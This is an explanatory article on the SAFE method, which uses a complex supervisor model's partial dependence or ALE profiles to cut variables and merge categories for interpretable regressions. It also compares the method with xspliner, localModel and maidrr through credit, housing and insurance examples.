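# The SAFE method: using complex models to engineer features for interpretable ones

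## What SAFE is for and where it came from

SAFE (Surrogate Assisted Feature Extraction) is a method for building predictive models that people can understand. It applies to tabular data, which is arranged in rows and columns, such as a bank's loan records. SAFE uses the behaviour of a complex model, trained on the data, to prepare variables for a simple model, which makes the predictions. Alicja Gosiewska, Przemysław Biecek and several colleagues and students in Warsaw developed the method in a series of papers between 2019 and 2021.

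A bank deciding who gets a loan may want to use logistic regression, which adds up a weighted contribution from each variable and turns the total into a probability of default. Its credit officers can check and dispute every weight, and they can tell rejected applicants what counted against them. A boosted ensemble, which sums the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, may predict defaults better, but nobody can follow that many trees at once. With SAFE, the bank trains the ensemble, finds the places along each variable where its predictions shift, and uses those places to create new yes-or-no variables for the logistic regression. *Lifting Interpretability-Performance Trade-off via Automated Feature Engineering* (Gosiewska and Biecek, 2020) applies this method to a public data set of good and bad credit risks. SAFE split loan length at 12 and 30 months. In the resulting logistic regression,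 a length between those two cuts added 0.58 to the log-odds (the scale on which logistic regression adds contributions), and anything longer added 1.11.

The ensemble is a black-box model, meaning one too complex for a person to follow. A person can read directly how a glass-box model works, as with a linear or logistic regression or a small tree. In SAFE, the black box is the supervisor model and the final glass box is the refined model. The natural baseline is a plain model, which is the same kind of glass box fitted on the original variables.

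Feature engineering means making new variables out of old ones before fitting a model. Analysts have long done it by hand, which takes a lot of time. Automated methods exist, the best known being principal component analysis, but Gosiewska and Biecek say the resulting features are hard to interpret, which defeats the purpose when the goal is an interpretable model.

For the bank, "better" usually means a higher AUC, the area under the ROC curve. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

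### The supposed price of a readable model

The bank's dilemma is an instance of the trade-off between interpretability and performance, which much of the literature takes for granted. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) describes belief in the trade-off as ingrained, even though researchers have no accepted definition of interpretability. The paper works without a definition by treating interpretability as a constraint on learning. A constraint shrinks the set of available models, so the best model in the smaller set cannot fit the data better than the best in the full set, though it can fit equally well. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), the trade-off arises when none of the accurate models is interpretable, which depends on the data set.

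Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, gave the trade-off a mathematical form. They begin with how people read a model: coefficient by coefficient for a linear regression, split by split for a tree. Each addition is an "interpretable step", and a chain of steps leads from the simplest model (all coefficients zero, say) to the finished one. The most basic measure of how hard a model $m$ is to read, its interpretability loss $\mathcal{L}(m)$, is the smallest number of steps that reaches it. For a linear model that is just the number of nonzero coefficients. Writing $c(m)$ for the model's prediction error, the problem becomes

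$$\min_{m}\; c(m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}(m) \le \ell .$$

Solving this problem for every ceiling $\ell$ gives a curve of the lowest error achievable at each level of readability. The price of interpretability is the extra error that comes with moving along this curve towards simpler models.

Counting steps is too crude because it ignores the errors of the intermediate models. In one example from Bertsimas and colleagues, the best formula for a child's age is 2.12 times height minus 0.94 times weight (both on a normalised scale). If the weight term comes first, the intermediate model predicts that heavier children are younger, and its error, 4.74, is more than double that of a model with no variables. They therefore also penalise the errors of intermediate models, with a parameter that sets how much the early steps matter compared with the later ones. The accuracy given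 up for interpretability then depends on what a given reader wants from an explanation, and it can be small. For test scores in Californian schools, they started from a model with a single variable, the share of pupils who qualify for a reduced-price lunch, and a mean squared error of 0.122. Four interpretable steps reduced the error to 0.097, compared with an optimum of 0.095.

SAFE relies on such a curve being specific to one class of models and one set of variables. Changing a linear regression's variables moves its curve. Gosiewska and Biecek accept that error rises with simplicity along a given curve, but they try to reach a better curve by changing the variables, which is why the title of their 2020 preprint includes the word "lifting".

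In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful variables, where, after preprocessing, logistic regressions and short lists of rules often perform about as well as boosted trees or neural networks. Some of her evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed data set, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant gains. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes a similar case in lending, where a simple model of loan default was just under 1% less accurate than an equivalent black box.

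Rudin's best-known example is weaker support than it looks. COMPAS, a score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, draws on more than 130 factors, and a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences has similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. But COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin thinks that people could probably read it if the company published it, so the comparison says little about what complexity buys. (Rudin adds that standard machine-learning methods do not seem to predict reoffending any better than interpretable ones, which is closer to the point.)

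Rudin also argues against the usual remedy, which is to keep the black box and explain it afterwards with a second model. The explanation cannot be completely faithful, because it would then equal the original model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a user cannot tell in which cases. Even when the two models make the same predictions, they may use different variables, so a bank might give a rejected applicant reasons that played no part in the rejection. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends using an interpretable model from the start.

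Rudin concedes that this takes work, including the domain expertise to construct good features, and accepts using black boxes to explore the data. SAFE is consistent with that position because it uses a black box to help construct features but not to make the decision.

### Four requirements and one idea

Gosiewska, Luboń and colleagues (2019), in *SAFE ML*, side with Rudin on explanations and set four requirements for a trustworthy model. It should perform well, meaning that its errors are rare or small on average. It should be auditable, so that people can check its stability, its fairness and its sensitivity to drift in the data. It should be interpretable, so that the people it affects can see its reasoning. The fourth requirement, automaticity, is more unusual and means that building the model should take little human effort. Automated tools already deliver performance with little effort,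 but according to the preprint, people who choose them give up auditability and interpretability. A carefully handmade regression is auditable and interpretable, but it performs less well and takes more effort to build.

SAFE is based on an idea that Gosiewska and colleagues argue for: black boxes often owe their accuracy to a useful representation of the data, which an analyst can extract and reuse. In the loan-length example, a logistic regression that receives the number of months can give it only one slope, so every extra month adds the same amount to the log-odds. If the true risk is flat for two years and then jumps, a single slope gets both parts wrong. A boosted ensemble finds the jump because its trees split variables at thresholds. Once the bank knows where the jump is, it can use it in a logistic regression too.

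Gosiewska and Biecek later formalized the goal as choosing a transformation $h$ of the variables and a glass-box model $g$ to minimize the loss $\mathcal{L}(g(h(x)), y)$, where $y$ is the actual outcomes and the loss measures prediction error. SAFE takes $h$ from the supervisor model instead of searching through every possible transformation.

The idea is plausible for jumps and bends in the effects of single variables. It is less plausible when a black box is accurate because it captures interactions, where one variable's effect depends on the value of another. For example, if long loans are risky only for applicants without savings, splitting loan length alone into intervals can't capture that pattern. The 2019 and 2020 preprints both leave the extraction of interactions to future work.

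### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

To find the jumps, SAFE needs a picture of how the supervisor model responds to one variable at a time. For numerical variables it uses the partial dependence profile, or PDP, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. The recipe is to set the variable to some value $z$ in every row of the data, leave everything else as it was, and average the model's predictions:

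$$\hat f_i(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f\left(z,\, x_{-i}^{j}\right)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $i$ marks the variable under study, $n$ is the number of rows, and $x_{-i}^{j}$ stands for the values of all the other variables in row $j$. Repeating this for many values of $z$ gives a curve. An invented example with three loan applicants shows the arithmetic:

| Applicant | Actual loan length | Predicted risk at 12 months | At 24 months | At 36 months |
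|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no savings | 18 months | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| B, some savings | 30 months | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| C, large savings | 33 months | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Average (the PDP) | | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.30 |

The profile barely changes between 12 and 24 months and then more than doubles, so a boundary belongs somewhere after 24. SAFE looks for such boundaries, called changepoints, automatically. *Partial-dependence Profiles*, a chapter from a textbook that Biecek co-wrote, describes a manual version of this, in which a difference between a flexible model's profile and a simple model's may suggest a transformation that would improve the simple model. In the chapter's apartment-price data, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) gives a U-shaped profile for construction year, with the oldest and newest buildings the most expensive. A linear regression on the raw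 year cannot fit that shape.

The table also shows that averaging hides the interaction between loan length and savings. Between 24 and 36 months, the predicted risk rises by 0.26 for applicant A but by only 0.04 for applicant C, a difference that the averages in the bottom row don't show.

Correlated variables cause a different problem. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) illustrates it with 200 observations of two strongly correlated variables. Computing the PDP where the first variable equals 0.3 requires predictions across the whole range of the second, although every real observation near 0.3 on the first is also near 0.3 on the second. Most of those predictions are for combinations that never occur in the data, and flexible models extrapolate badly. Averaging only over real observations near 0.3 on the first variable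 avoids this extrapolation but mixes the effects of the two variables.

Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects or ALE, averages changes in prediction instead of predictions. It divides the variable's range into intervals. Within each interval it takes only the rows that really fall there, computes how much each row's prediction changes from the lower edge to the upper, and averages those changes. Then it adds the averages up from left to right. In the table, only A's loan lies between 12 and 24 months, so the first change is 0.02. B and C lie between 24 and 36 months, with changes of 0.18 and 0.04, which average 0.11. The accumulated effect at 36 months is therefore 0.13, whereas the PDP rises by 0.18 over the same range. The gap arises because ALE ignores the large jump for A at loan lengths far from A's own. (A final step shifts the whole curve so that its average is zero, which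 leaves its shape alone.)

### From student projects to a journal article

Gosiewska, Aleksandra Gacek, Piotr Luboń and Biecek wrote the February 2019 preprint *SAFE ML*. Gacek and Luboń wrote the Python package, SafeTransformer, in a research workshop class at Warsaw University of Technology, according to its *SAFE* page on PyPI, the public index of Python software. The R package, rSAFE, began as part of Anna Gierlak's master's thesis at the same university, according to its page at ModelOriented, a collection of open-source modelling tools. Biecek supervised the thesis and leads MI².AI, a Warsaw research group that develops methods for explaining and auditing predictive models.

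In February 2020 Gosiewska and Biecek released a second preprint, in which they stated the problem formally and ran a benchmark on 30 data sets, up from 11 in the first. They thanked Anna Kozak for discussions and for work on the figures. Kozak joined them as a co-author on the journal version, *Simpler is better*, published in *Decision Support Systems* in 2021.

Gosiewska, Kozak and Biecek make three claims in the article's abstract: that extracting information from complex models may improve the performance of simpler ones, that the common belief that complex models outperform simpler ones is a questionable "myth", and that the method works in a real-life application, which the article presents. The first claim is modest, since a few good examples would show that such improvement is possible. The second needs much more evidence, especially alongside the abstract's statement that one can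 "very often" simplify a complex model without compromising its performance. It is also broader than in the 2020 abstract, which made both claims about linear models only.

In the SAFE preprints and packages, the "surrogate" is the complex model that supplies the features. The name can mislead because in most writing on explainable machine learning, a surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complex one, which is the practice Rudin attacks. The 2021 article calls the complex model a "supervisor" instead, but the old name has lingered. R-bloggers' *Simplify your model* (2021), a post by the same three researchers, expands the acronym as "Supervised Assisted Feature Extraction" in its title and as "Surrogate Assisted" in its text.

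The refined model learns from the actual outcomes (who repaid and who defaulted) and makes its own predictions instead of imitating the supervisor model, so Rudin's complaint about unfaithful explanations does not apply to it. But it takes its cuts from the supervisor, so if the supervisor puts a jump in the wrong place, the refined model will have a boundary in the wrong place too.

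## Building a readable model with SAFE, step by step

SAFE's goal is to find a transformation $h$ and a glass-box model $g$ that together minimise the loss $\mathcal{L}(g(h(x)), y)$. Trying every way of cutting up every variable is infeasible, so SAFE first chooses $h$, one variable at a time, from the supervisor model's behaviour, and then fits $g$ in the ordinary way. In Gosiewska and Biecek's formulation, $h$ turns each variable into a row of zeros and ones that marks an interval or a group of categories. This two-step approach is fast, but the cuts taken from the supervisor may not be the best ones for the glass-box model.

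The first step is to fit the supervisor, which can be any model that returns a number for each row. For classification, that number is usually a predicted probability. The second step is to compute a profile for each numerical variable. Both preprints describe the PDP here, but the R package, rSAFE, uses ALE unless the analyst asks for the PDP. By default, rSAFE computes each profile at 50 grid points from 200 rows of data, according to the package manual, *Surrogate-Assisted Feature Extraction* (Gosiewska, Gierlak and Biecek, 2022). The choice of rows can change where the cuts fall. Version 0.1.2 removed the fixed random seeds from these functions, according to the changelog on CRAN, the main archive of R packages, so an analyst who wants the same cuts twice has to set a seed.

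### Cutting numerical variables

A profile is a list of numbers in order, and SAFE treats it like a time series in which it looks for shifts. Each way of dividing the list into segments has a total cost

$$\sum_{k=1}^{m+1} C(s_k) + \beta m,$$

where $m$ is the number of changepoints, $C(s_k)$ measures how much the values within segment $k$ differ from each other, and $\beta$ is the penalty. More changepoints make the segments more uniform, but each one adds $\beta$. The best division has the lowest total.

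Take the series 2, 2, 2, 2, 7, 7, 7, 7 and let $C$ be the sum of squared distances from a segment's mean. Without a cut, the mean is 4.5, every value is 2.5 away from it, and $C$ is 8 × 6.25 = 50. With a cut in the middle, both segments are constant and the total is 0 + $\beta$. A cut one place too early leaves a 2 among the 7s and gives a total of 20 + $\beta$. The middle cut therefore gives the lowest total for any penalty below 50, and a second cut would add $\beta$ again without reducing the squared distances.

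A profile of 50 values can be divided in more than 500 trillion ways. Both SAFE packages use the PELT algorithm, which finds the best division without listing them all. It works from left to right, building the best division of the first $v$ values from the best divisions of shorter stretches, and drops any position that can no longer be the last changepoint. According to the documentation of ruptures, the Python library SafeTransformer uses for PELT, the average running time grows linearly with the length of the series under certain conditions.

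rSAFE replaces squared error with a cost based on the empirical distribution, meaning the share of values that fall below various thresholds. The source code, *Identifying Changes in a Series Using PELT Algorithm*, takes up to ten thresholds from the profile's own quantiles and computes

$$C(s) = \frac{2\log(2n-1)}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |s|\,H(F_k(s)), \qquad H(p) = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

Here $n$ is the length of the profile, $K$ the number of thresholds, $|s|$ the number of values in the segment, and $F_k(s)$ the share of them below threshold $k$, with ties counting half. A segment has a low cost if its values lie mostly on the same side of each threshold. For the series of 2s and 7s, the cost is 24.4 without a cut and 15.0 with one. The default penalty, a version of the modified Bayesian information criterion (MBIC), is $3\log n$, or 6.2 for eight values. The cut lowers the cost by 9.4,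 which is more than the penalty, so rSAFE makes the cut too.

This formula uses only the order of the profile's values, so a step from 2.00 to 2.01 can produce a cut as easily as a step from 2 to 7. If a profile rises at every grid point, the cuts fall at the same grid positions wherever the steep part is. A loan-risk profile that rises slowly and then jumps at 24 months would get the same cuts as one that jumps at 40. Exactly flat stretches, which tree ensembles can produce, do help to locate a jump because their values are tied.

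Squared error does respond to the size of a jump, but it also depends on the units. When the toy series is divided by ten to resemble a profile of probabilities, its squared error without a cut falls from 50 to 0.5. SAFE's Python documentation gives squared error and a penalty of 3 as the defaults, and with those settings the rescaled series loses its cut.

If PELT finds no changepoint, the rSAFE code in *Calculating a Transformation of a Continuous Feature Using PDP/ALE Plot* cuts the variable at its median anyway, or into more equal-sized groups if the analyst asks for them. It leaves a variable uncut only if its profile has two points or fewer. So an interval in rSAFE's output isn't always evidence that the supervisor's predictions shift there.

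### Merging categories and choosing features

For a categorical variable, SAFE puts every possible category into every row, records the supervisor's predictions, and merges categories that produce similar predictions. It merges them by hierarchical clustering, which starts with each category on its own and repeatedly joins the two closest groups. In a hotel-booking example from R-bloggers, SAFE used a random forest's predictions of cancellations to merge three deposit types into two, separating customers who had paid a deposit from those who hadn't.

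rSAFE measures the distance between two groups by their least similar members. It decides when to stop with the gap statistic, which compares the tightness of the groups with what clustering finds in reference data that has no real groups (500 sets of it by default). SafeTransformer follows the same outline with different parts, according to its page on PyPI:

| Step | rSAFE | SafeTransformer |
|---|---|---|
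| Profile | ALE by default, PDP on request | PDP |
| Changepoint cost | Order of the profile's values | Squared error |
| Default penalty | $3\log n$ (11.7 for 50 grid points) | 3 |
| Joining categories | Least similar members (complete linkage) | Smallest rise in within-group variance (Ward) |
| Number of groups | Gap statistic | Sharpest bend, or knee, in a curve |

In a 2019 preprint, Gosiewska and colleagues test both kinds of transformation on artificial data with a known answer. The data set has 500 rows, a numerical variable whose effect jumps at −3 and 2.5, and a categorical variable whose 40 levels form three groups. With a boosted ensemble as the supervisor, SAFE cut the numerical variable into three intervals and merged the 40 levels into three groups that almost matched the true ones. However, true step functions are the easiest case for SAFE because it produces steps.

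The analyst can then let rSAFE choose between the original and transformed version of each variable. *Performing Feature Selection on the Dataset with Transformed Variables* starts from a linear or logistic regression on all the original variables. The procedure goes through them once, replacing each with its transformed version if that lowers the model's AIC (Akaike information criterion), which is twice the number of parameters minus twice the log-likelihood. It never drops a variable or revisits a choice, so the order of the columns can affect the result.

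The last step is to fit the refined model on the chosen features. A variable with three intervals enters a regression as two yes-or-no columns, with the third interval as the baseline.

### The apartments example

ModelOriented's *Surrogate Assisted Feature Extraction in R* runs through the whole procedure on artificial data about flats in Warsaw. The aim is to predict the price per square metre from the construction year, surface area, floor, number of rooms and district. A random forest fitted on 1,000 flats is the supervisor, and the penalty is 25, about twice the default. rSAFE proposes these features:

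| Variable | Proposed intervals or groups | Form kept by AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Construction year | Up to 1937; 1938–1992; after 1992 | New |
| Surface (m²) | Up to 47; 48–101; over 101 | Original |
| Floor | Up to 5; above 5 | Original |
| Rooms | Up to 3; more than 3 | Original |
| District | Śródmieście; Mokotów, Ochota and Żoliborz; the other six | New |

The cuts for floor and rooms are probably forced median cuts. Under rSAFE's formula, splitting a six-point profile can reduce the loss by at most 19.9, so a variable with only six values could never get a real changepoint at a penalty of 25. The AIC step rejected both cuts, which is a good reason not to skip it.

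The refined linear regression has eight coefficients, counting the intercept, and the plain one has fourteen. Most of the saving comes from the districts, which need two columns instead of nine. Construction year needs one more than before, and in return the regression can follow that variable's U-shaped profile. The price is coarseness. Flats built in 1938 and 1992 get the same contribution, while flats built in 1937 and 1938 may get very different ones. (Smooth curves called splines avoid such jumps.)

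ModelOriented reports that the refined regression is generally more accurate than the plain one, but the comparison is uneven. The demo fits the plain model on 1,000 flats and the refined model on 3,000 others, and it also tests the two models on different flats. The extra data probably didn't matter much, because 1,000 rows are plenty for fourteen coefficients and more rows wouldn't help a straight line fit a U shape. Still, fitting both models on the same rows would have removed the doubt without extra work.

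### Reading the credit model

The logistic regression for credit risk shows what a reader gets at the end. Raising $e$ to the power of one of its log-odds coefficients gives an odds ratio, the factor by which the feature multiplies the odds. Gosiewska and Biecek list five of them:

| Feature | Baseline | Coefficient | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan of over 12 and up to 30 months | Up to 12 months | 0.58 | 1.79 |
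| Loan of over 30 months | Up to 12 months | 1.11 | 3.03 |
| Age over 28 and up to 44 | Up to 28 | −0.30 | 0.74 |
| Age over 44 | Up to 28 | −0.54 | 0.58 |
| Credit history "no credits" or "all paid" | Other histories | 0.96 | 2.61 |

The preprint doesn't state whether the model predicts good or bad credit, but the signs of the coefficients for loan length and age make more sense if it predicts bad credit. On that reading, an applicant with a 20% risk on a one-year loan (odds of 0.25) would have a 31% risk on a two-year loan (odds of 0.45) and a 43% risk on a three-year loan. A credit officer can work this out on paper. The officer can also question the result for credit history, since an applicant who has paid everything back would not expect that to count against them.

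The refined model has 25 parameters, compared with 49 in the plain one. The reduction must come from merging categories, because each numerical variable starts with one coefficient and still has at least one after being split into intervals (loan length went from one to two).

On the one train/test split of ten that Gosiewska and Biecek chose for this illustration, the AUC rose from 0.78 for the plain model to 0.79 for the refined one, equal to the supervisor's. Averaged over all ten splits, the plain model scored 0.79 and the refined model 0.77, a small difference compared with the variation between splits (standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.03). For this data set, the reason to use SAFE is that it gives a shorter model, since the gain in AUC did not appear in the average.

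### Where the procedure goes wrong

Of SAFE's settings, the penalty most directly controls how readable the model is. PyPI's demo of SafeTransformer uses a penalty of 0.84 to predict house prices in the Boston Housing data, which has 506 rows. It cuts LSTAT, the percentage of residents whom the data set classes as "lower status", into 18 intervals. One runs from 9.67 to 9.85 and the next from 9.85 to 10.02. The mean squared error on test data is 13.6, against 29.3 for a plain linear regression, but the SAFE model has 17 coefficients for this one variable, and a separate price effect for neighbourhoods between 9.67% and 9.85% is hard to defend. The penalty's effect also depends on the currency unit. Prices in the data are in thousands of dollars, and switching to dollars would multiply every squared error by a million, leaving a penalty of 0.84 with almost no effect.

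Cuts that are too coarse lose information. A second rSAFE demo predicts which employees will leave a company, using a boosted ensemble of 10,000 trees as the supervisor and a penalty of 20. It uses separate rows for fitting the supervisor, finding the cuts, fitting the refined model and testing it. This is cleaner than reusing the same rows but requires a lot of data (here 14,999 employees). The supervisor identified 91% of the leavers, the refined logistic regression 73% and the plain one 37%. They wrongly flagged 3%, 7% and 8% of those who stayed, respectively.

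The same demo also trained a new boosted ensemble on SAFE's features, and it scored 73%, the same as the refined regression. Both ensembles used the software's default of one split per tree, so neither could represent interactions. The drop from 91% to 73% therefore seems to come from coarse intervals, such as the single cut at three for years at the company.

When variables are correlated, SAFE can put cuts in the wrong place, because the PDP averages predictions for combinations that never occur. In the rSAFE manual, Gosiewska and colleagues strongly recommend ALE unless the variables are uncorrelated. SafeTransformer's description mentions only the PDP. ALE doesn't prevent this problem in the categorical step as the preprints describe it, because putting every category into every row creates the same unrealistic combinations. If expensive districts contain only small flats, the supervisor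 model's predictions for large flats there still affect which districts SAFE merges.

Interactions can vanish from the profiles entirely. Suppose that $y = x_1 x_2$, that $x_1$ averages zero, and that $x_2$ is equally often +1 and −1 whatever the value of $x_1$. Raising $x_1$ by one raises the prediction by one in half the rows and lowers it by one in the other half, so the average doesn't change and both the PDP and ALE are flat. If a profile is exactly flat, rSAFE forces a cut at the median. In practice the profile will drift slightly, and because rSAFE's cost function uses only the order of the values, it can turn the drift into changepoints. The new feature doesn't help predict $y$ in either case. A supervisor that had learned the product could predict $y$ perfectly while the refined model did no better than guessing the mean.

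rSAFE includes a search for interactions, which is off by default. *Detecting Interactions via Permutation Approach* shuffles one variable and records how each prediction changes, does the same with a second variable, and then shuffles both. If the two don't interact, the joint change equals the sum of the separate ones. The function returns a table of the pairs for which the discrepancy is large in enough rows.

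In the example above, shuffling leaves $x_2$ unchanged in about half the rows, and those rows show no discrepancy. At most about half the rows can therefore count toward the threshold. That is enough when the search runs as part of the extraction, where rSAFE uses a threshold of 25%, but borderline when an analyst calls the function directly, where the threshold is 50%.

### The state of the software

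rSAFE still installs and runs, but its development seems to have stopped. R Observatory's *rSAFE*, in data from October 2026, dates both the latest release (0.1.4) and the last activity in the code repository to 13 August 2022. That release only fixed compatibility and a class check. The package passes all 13 of CRAN's automated checks, has two open issues, and had about 2,700 downloads in the past year. No other package depends on it. ModelOriented (2026) built it successfully on 12 November.

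SafeTransformer looks older, as its latest version listed on PyPI, 0.0.5, was uploaded with Python 3.5. Its Boston Housing demo no longer runs as written on current versions of scikit-learn, the standard Python machine-learning library, because they no longer include that data set. PyPI also hosts a separate package, safe-transformer-fixed, version 0.1.0, uploaded with Python 3.11. Its description still has instructions for installing the original.

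## Other routes to a readable additive model

A refined regression from SAFE is an additive model, which means its prediction is a sum of separate contributions from each variable. In SAFE, these contributions are step functions. Other methods use smooth curves, and some learn the curves without a black box.

### xspliner keeps the curve

Igras and Biecek (2019) released the R package xspliner in the same year as the first SAFE preprint. It starts as SAFE does, with a black box and a PDP or ALE profile for each numerical variable. SAFE would then cut the profile into intervals, but xspliner approximates it with a spline, a curve made of polynomial pieces that join smoothly. It replaces each value of the variable with the height of the curve at that value and uses the result in a generalised linear model. (This family includes linear and logistic regression. Its members add up weighted variables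 and turn the total into a prediction with a fixed function.)

ModelOriented demonstrates the package on the Boston Housing data. A random forest predicts the median house price, in thousands of dollars, from the average number of rooms (rm), the percentage of "lower status" residents (lstat) and the concentration of nitrogen oxides in the air (nox). Only nox gets a curve. The demo computes its PDP at 40 grid points and approximates it with a cubic spline of basis dimension 10, which limits how much the curve can bend. Writing $\tilde f$ for the spline, the final model is

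$$\text{price} = -34.30 + 5.24\,\text{rm} - 0.53\,\text{lstat} + 1.32\,\tilde f(\text{nox}).$$

The height of the curve is the forest's average predicted price at that level of pollution. The coefficient of 1.32 stretches this curve, so where the curve rises by $1,000, the regression's prediction rises by about $1,320. Between nox levels of 0.385 and 0.447, for example, the curve rises by $317, so the regression adds roughly $420. A coefficient of 1 would copy the forest's curve unchanged, and 0 would remove nox from the model. The printed output tests the coefficient against 0, but its distance from 1, about two standard errors here, is more informative. Random forests tend to flatten extremes because they average many trees, which may be why the regression stretches the curve.

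The standard error, 0.16, is probably too small. The software treats the converted column as a measured variable, like the number of rooms, but the forest learned the curve from the same 506 rows. A new sample would change the forest, the curve and the coefficient, and the standard error accounts only for the change in the coefficient. The software also counts just four coefficients and ignores the bends in the spline. Since the curve already follows some of the chance patterns in these prices, it will look like a better predictor here than it would on new data. Resampling the rows and repeating every step, including the forest, would give a more realistic standard error. SAFE's regressions have the same problem because their cuts also come from a model trained on the outcomes.

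For categorical variables, xspliner relies on another Warsaw package, factorMerger. According to *Methods and xspliner environment*, the default input is the black box's individual responses, meaning its prediction for each separate row as the category changes, with no averaging. Sitko and Biecek (2017), in *The Merging Path Plot*, describe the merging. Like SAFE's, it joins the two closest groups at each step, but the closest groups are those whose merger costs the least likelihood. It then picks the stage with the lowest value of

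$$-2\ell + p\,k,$$

where $\ell$ is the log-likelihood, $k$ the number of groups and $p$ a penalty. A penalty of 2 gives the AIC. Igras (2019), in *Automate your work*, lists xspliner's default as 3, so a merger pays off only if it costs less than 1.5 units of log-likelihood.

That leaves little room for merging, because a model's predictions contain much less noise than real outcomes do, so even small differences between categories look reliable. Igras predicts the petal width of 150 iris flowers, and the default keeps all three species separate, but the final regression doesn't clearly distinguish two of them, with an estimated difference of 0.17 and a standard error of 0.16.

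Splines also need a variable with enough distinct values. When Igras tries to convert every variable in another Boston model, xspliner stops with an error at rad, an index of highway access that takes only nine values. The solution is to leave rad as it is.

The package is no longer on CRAN, which removed it on 8 September 2022 because of uncorrected check problems, according to R Observatory's *xspliner*. R Observatory's *factorMerger* shows that CRAN had removed the factorMerger package two weeks earlier. That removal may have caused some of the problems.

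### One multiplier or several coefficients

SAFE takes less from the black box than xspliner does. In the credit model, the supervisor supplied the boundaries for loan length, but the regression estimated the coefficients from the actual outcomes. If the boundaries were right but the supervisor's risk estimates between them were wrong, the regression could have corrected those estimates. xspliner takes the whole shape of the curve from the black box and uses the outcomes only to scale it. If a forest overestimates the risk of medium loans relative to long ones, that error remains in the xspliner model, because no single multiplier can remove it. But xspliner needs only one coefficient per variable, no matter how complicated the curve is, which helps when data are scarce.

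Steps are easier to read than splines when somebody has to apply the model by hand or explain a decision. A lender can write "Your loan is longer than 30 months" in a letter to a rejected applicant. Steps also suit effects with real thresholds, such as a retirement age, which a spline would smooth into a slope. Their drawback is the coarseness seen in the apartments example.

Curves are better than steps for effects that change gradually, provided the reader has a plot. Without one, the reader can learn very little from the coefficient. For example, a coefficient of 1.32 isn't enough to tell whether pollution raises or lowers prices. Steps lose their advantage when there are too many. The SAFE demo that cut LSTAT into 18 intervals would have been easier to read as a curve.

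### Explaining a model and replacing it

Igras and Biecek say that an xspliner model "may be treated as explanation" of the black box behind it, whereas SAFE's refined model is meant to replace the black box. An explanation should therefore be judged by how closely it matches the black box's predictions, including the wrong ones, and a replacement by how well it predicts the actual outcomes, whether or not it agrees with the black box.

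localModel, an R package by Biecek and Staniak (2021), in *localModel*, only explains. It takes one prediction at a time and, like SAFE, turns variables into intervals and groups of categories. ModelOriented's *Methodology behind localModel package* sets out the steps:

1. For each numerical variable, vary its value in the chosen row alone, record the black box's predictions, and use a small decision tree to find the interval around the row's actual value. For each categorical variable, use a tree with one split to divide the categories in two.
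2. Make many copies of the row and, in each, move a random selection of variables out of their interval or group.
3. Run the black box on the copies and fit a LASSO regression (one that shrinks weak coefficients to zero) to its predictions.

*Code Examples in R* applies localModel to a random forest's prediction for an eight-year-old boy travelling first class on the *Titanic*. Being male has a coefficient of −0.402, and being 15 or younger has one of +0.120. These coefficients describe how the forest treats passengers like this boy. They are not meant for predicting who survived, and the last step, which fits them, does not use the actual outcomes. Gosiewska and colleagues distinguish localModel from SAFE in the same way.

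xspliner is harder to place because it fits its regression to the outcomes and then offers it as an explanation. ModelOriented suggests that the regression is a good interpretation of the black box if the two perform similarly. This doesn't follow. Two yes-or-no classifiers that are each right 80% of the time can disagree on up to 40% of cases. xspliner has functions for comparing the two models' predictions directly, and anyone who wants an explanation should use those instead.

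Readers can also use the multipliers to spot where the regression may misrepresent the black box. In Igras's second Boston model, which predicts whether an area borders the Charles River, the multiplier for house price is −76, so the regression turns the black box's curve upside down and greatly stretches it. A difference in scale or in which class the curve tracks may explain part of this, but it is doubtful that the regression shows how the black box uses prices.

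xspliner can serve as a replacement too. Igras, in *xspliner*, a conference talk from 2020, builds a regression from a boosted ensemble and puts it inside a credit-scoring tool, which gives the lender a report on each decision. The regression makes those decisions, so its coefficients are the actual reasons for them, as in SAFE.

### maidrr and the price of car insurance

In *When stakes are high*, Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté (2020) present the most similar method to SAFE developed outside Warsaw. Their R package, maidrr, groups the values of each variable by a black box's partial dependence and fits a generalised linear model to the groups. They intend this model to replace the black box in production, because insurers in most jurisdictions must document their pricing for a regulator.

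For each variable, maidrr chooses the grouping that minimises

$$\sum_{q} w_q\,(z_q-\tilde z_q)^2+\lambda\log k.$$

Here $z_q$ is the PDP at the variable's $q$th value, $\tilde z_q$ is the average PDP in that value's group, $w_q$ is the share of policyholders with that value, and $k$ is the number of groups. Unlike rSAFE, maidrr therefore gives more weight to common values and to large jumps. It chooses the penalty $\lambda$ by cross-validation, trying many values and keeping the one whose regression best predicts claims in rows left out of the fitting. A variable that ends up with a single group drops out. The method also looks for pairs of variables that interact strongly in the black box, subtracts their separate profiles from their joint one, and groups what remains. The closest SAFE comes to this is rSAFE's optional table of interacting pairs.

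Henckaerts and colleagues tested maidrr on six motor insurance portfolios of 67,856 to 677,925 policyholders. The black box was a boosted ensemble that predicted the number of claims. One of the resulting models has a baseline of 0.09 claims a year and predicts 47% as many claims for a policy limited to 8,000 kilometres as for an unlimited one. It also predicts 72% more claims for women than for men. EU rules forbid insurers to use sex in setting prices, and an insurer would see this problem immediately in the list of coefficients.

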